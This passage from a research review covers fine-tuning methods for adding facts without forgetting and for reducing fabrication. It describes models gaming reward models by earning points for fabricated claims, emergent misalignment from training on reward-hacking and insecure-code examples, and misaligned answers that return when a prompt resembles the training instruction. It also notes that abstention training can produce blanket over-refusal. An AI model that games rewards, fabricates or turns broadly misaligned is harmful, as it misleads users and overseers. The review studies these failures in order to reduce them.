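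Removing unknown claims should also prevent forgetting, though Becker and colleagues did not measure this. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on known facts kept nearly all their old ones. The drawback is that the model learns no new facts from SFT. To add facts, Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval, which gives the model documents to read, or continued pre-training. A developer could also do this pre-training before SFT, so that the SFT answers no longer contain anything unknown to the model.

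### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Some developers do want SFT to teach new facts, and self-distillation lets them do so with much less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model for one pass on well-known facts, which taught it the question format. They froze a copy of this model, called the teacher, and continued training the original, called the student, on known and unknown facts together. The student's loss has two parts:

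loss = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, which falls as the training answer becomes more probable. L_distill penalises the student for moving away from the teacher:

L_distill = τ² × average over answer tokens of Σ_y p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability the teacher assigns to a token y, and q(y) is the student's. The sum is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The temperature τ makes both distributions sharper or flatter before the comparison, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

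Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the teacher gives 10% to Greece, 50% to Italy and 40% to Spain. The ordinary loss would push Greece towards 100%. With λ = 1 and, for simplicity, τ = 1, the total loss is lowest halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities, at 55% for Greece, 25% for Italy and 20% for Spain. Greece is then the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact, but its output has changed much less than it would under the ordinary loss.

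In the main experiment, accuracy on old facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 under ordinary SFT. The model still learned almost as many new facts, finishing less than 1.5 points below ordinary SFT. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so the loss has no term for Milan or any other old fact outside them. The smaller changes probably protect these facts by leaving the representations of similar places mostly unchanged.

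Keeping the weights close to their starting values worked less well than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tried two penalties on changes to the weights, as well as weight decay and LoRA at several settings. Final accuracy on old facts was between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. So limiting changes to the model's outputs seems to matter more than limiting changes to its weights.

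A developer who doesn't want the model to learn the new facts can train only its attention layers. A model trained this way learned 1% of the unknown facts but correctly answered 94.6% of the known training questions and 93.1% of the held-out ones. Held-out accuracy was 78.0% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data.

Both methods also worked on the Alpaca instruction data. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The "Preferred answers" figures come from AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges answer quality.

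| Training on Alpaca | Preferred answers | Final accuracy on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation did not visibly reduce answer quality, but training only the attention layers lost some of the improvement. On the small factual test, self-distillation and ordinary SFT differed by about 13 correct answers, which is encouraging but modest evidence that self-distillation helps on real instruction data. Self-distillation also takes more computation, because the teacher has to process every training example as well.

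Kaplan and colleagues did not measure fabrication, and neither method necessarily reduces it. Training only the attention layers could even increase it, because the model is still trained to answer thousands of questions whose answers it fails to learn. According to Kang and colleagues, a model in that position lowers its loss by learning to guess. A developer who uses either method should still test whether the model abstains on questions it can't answer.

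### What later training stages add

Most developers follow SFT with preference training and reinforcement learning, which can undo some of the damage. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on the 500 biographies and showed how much changed besides the number of refusals.

| Last completed stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
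| Preference training (DPO) | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| RL with automatically checked answers | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |

Recall Rewrite lost half of the supported claims, but the later stages of OLMo 3's training did not reduce them. After preference training, the model refused to write about 200 people yet made more supported claims in total, because the biographies it wrote contained about 17 each, up from nine after SFT. The share of supported claims on WildHalu barely changed (77.9%, 76.6% and 78.5%), so most of the gain was on obscure people.

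Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to the OLMo 3 base model. With SFT alone, the model scored 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than any official version, but only 47.3% on biographies, lower than the finished model. The training data differed, so this is not a controlled comparison of the methods. Nobody has tested whether a model trained with Recall Rewrite during SFT would gain as much from the later stages.

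When RL relies on a reward model, gaps in the reward model's knowledge can undermine training. Suppose a language model gains 2 points for each true claim and loses 3 for each false one. Mistaking a false claim for a true one earns the language model 2 points for a fabrication, whereas mistaking a true claim for a false one only teaches it to leave that claim out. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to anything unfamiliar.

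To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, had a fact-checker score its answers, and trained a second copy of Llama 2 7B to predict the scores. Both copies have the same gaps in their knowledge, and the first is usually wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so the second learns to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. Some of those answers contained true claims that Llama 2 had never learned, so this reward model learned that unfamiliar claims often deserve high scores. The behaviour-cloning problem can therefore occur in the rewards as well as the answers.

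| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with conservative rewards made at least as many true claims as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. Its answers became vaguer when it knew less. It described *Sam and Friends* as a series of short films with puppets, which is close to the truth, whereas the SFT model invented a yellow dog. The approach needs an accurate fact-checker to label answers, but it requires far fewer labels than scoring every answer during RL.

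### When reinforcement learning increases guessing

RL can also make fabrication worse if abstaining never earns a reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Even so, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. On word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The models had seldom refused even before training.

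The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, in which OpenAI's o3-mini had removed a necessary quantity or made a condition ambiguous. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unsolvable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in a benchmark called SelfAware, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its data.

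The reward explains why training on mathematics might lead a model to admit ignorance of facts. Let u be the probability, in the model's estimate, that a question has no answer, and let p be its chance of being right if there is one. Answering earns (1 − u)p points on average and refusing earns u, so the model should refuse when

u > (1 − u)p

Suppose a model scores one point for a correct answer or for refusing an unanswerable question, and zero otherwise. If it assigns a 10% chance to a question being unanswerable, and would be right 5% of the time if the question is answerable, its expected score is 0.1 for refusing and 0.045 for answering. A model that is very unlikely to answer correctly should therefore refuse even if the question is probably answerable.

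This change could also produce too many refusals. For answerable questions, Shi, Zhao and Song measured accuracy only in mathematics and a little physics. A model that refused all factual questions would also score close to 100% on SelfAware, so that result doesn't show that the model can distinguish the factual questions it can answer from those it can't.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work for the view that RL for reasoning has increased hallucination, and they test a remedy. On any short question, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.1 and a wrong answer earns nothing, so a model should answer if it is more than 10% sure. They also train the models on longer answers, which earn a reward only if every claim is supported.

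On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 66% to 29% of questions. About two thirds of that drop came from abstentions and the rest from a rise in correct answers, from 34% to 45%. The training set included TriviaQA questions, which may have helped. On the much harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 71% to 13%, but correct answers fell too, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The models learned to abstain early in training, before their accuracy improved.

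In longer factual answers, Qwen3-4B's average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, but the share of claims that were supported rose from 29% to 76%. The average answer therefore contained more supported claims (6.1, up from 4.8), even though the model now refused about 30% of the requests. MiMo-7B improved less, and its supported claims fell from about 3.8 to 3.1 per answer. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B lost 2.5 points on one and none on the other, while MiMo-7B gained more than ten points on both.

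*REIN* (2026) rewards "I don't know" when none of the model's sampled attempts is correct, whereas a fixed reward for abstaining applies whether or not the model knows the answer. This ties abstention to the model's own knowledge, as Kang and colleagues' training labels do. *REIN* reports that its measure of hallucination fell by 58–72%, while the models still answered 86–91% of questions on average.

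It remains unclear how common the problem is in finished models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes disagreement about models that have gone through every stage of post-training. OLMo 3 is a counterexample because its unsupported claims fell again during RL. The effect of RL probably depends on how abstention is rewarded and on what the model learned in earlier stages.

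### Preventing broader changes in character

None of the remedies described so far directly targets emergent misalignment, which can begin with answers that a model knows to be false. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by adding to the training prompts an explicit instruction to show the unwanted trait. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without that instruction, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

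The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. A Spanish answer to an English question is normally improbable, so training has to change the model to make it likely. If the instruction already makes that answer likely, training on it changes the model little.

The same method, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on harmless answers about unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The insecure-code model still learned to write insecure code. A very similar instruction that did not mention flaws in the code had no effect, so the wording matters.

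However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the trait can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. After inoculated training on false but harmless trivia answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when the prompt included the instruction again. When the training answers included the reasoning of the model that wrote them, the rate fell to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning gave an innocent explanation for each wrong answer. They trained no model on these answers without the instruction, so we can't tell how much misalignment the instruction prevented.

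Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait, such as a tendency to make things up, and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, note that earlier tests of the method checked only whether models kept their general abilities. They steered three models, mainly with vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the method still changed how the models refused requests. The size of the change depended on the trait. A developer who uses the method to reduce fabrication should therefore repeat the safety tests.

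Mixing carefully chosen ordinary examples into the training data may be a better defence during training than either method. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it worked best in a comparison by Kaczér and colleagues that included preventative steering with an "evil" vector and a penalty similar to self-distillation. However, mixing can also hide misalignment from general tests.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not try any of these remedies on their datasets of single false facts. Their results suggest another remedy, because models became less misaligned when the examples placed a false fact in a coherent world. A developer who has to teach a model about a new prime minister could write examples that explain the election and its consequences, then check whether the model both repeats the update and believes it. Nobody has tested this with true updates.
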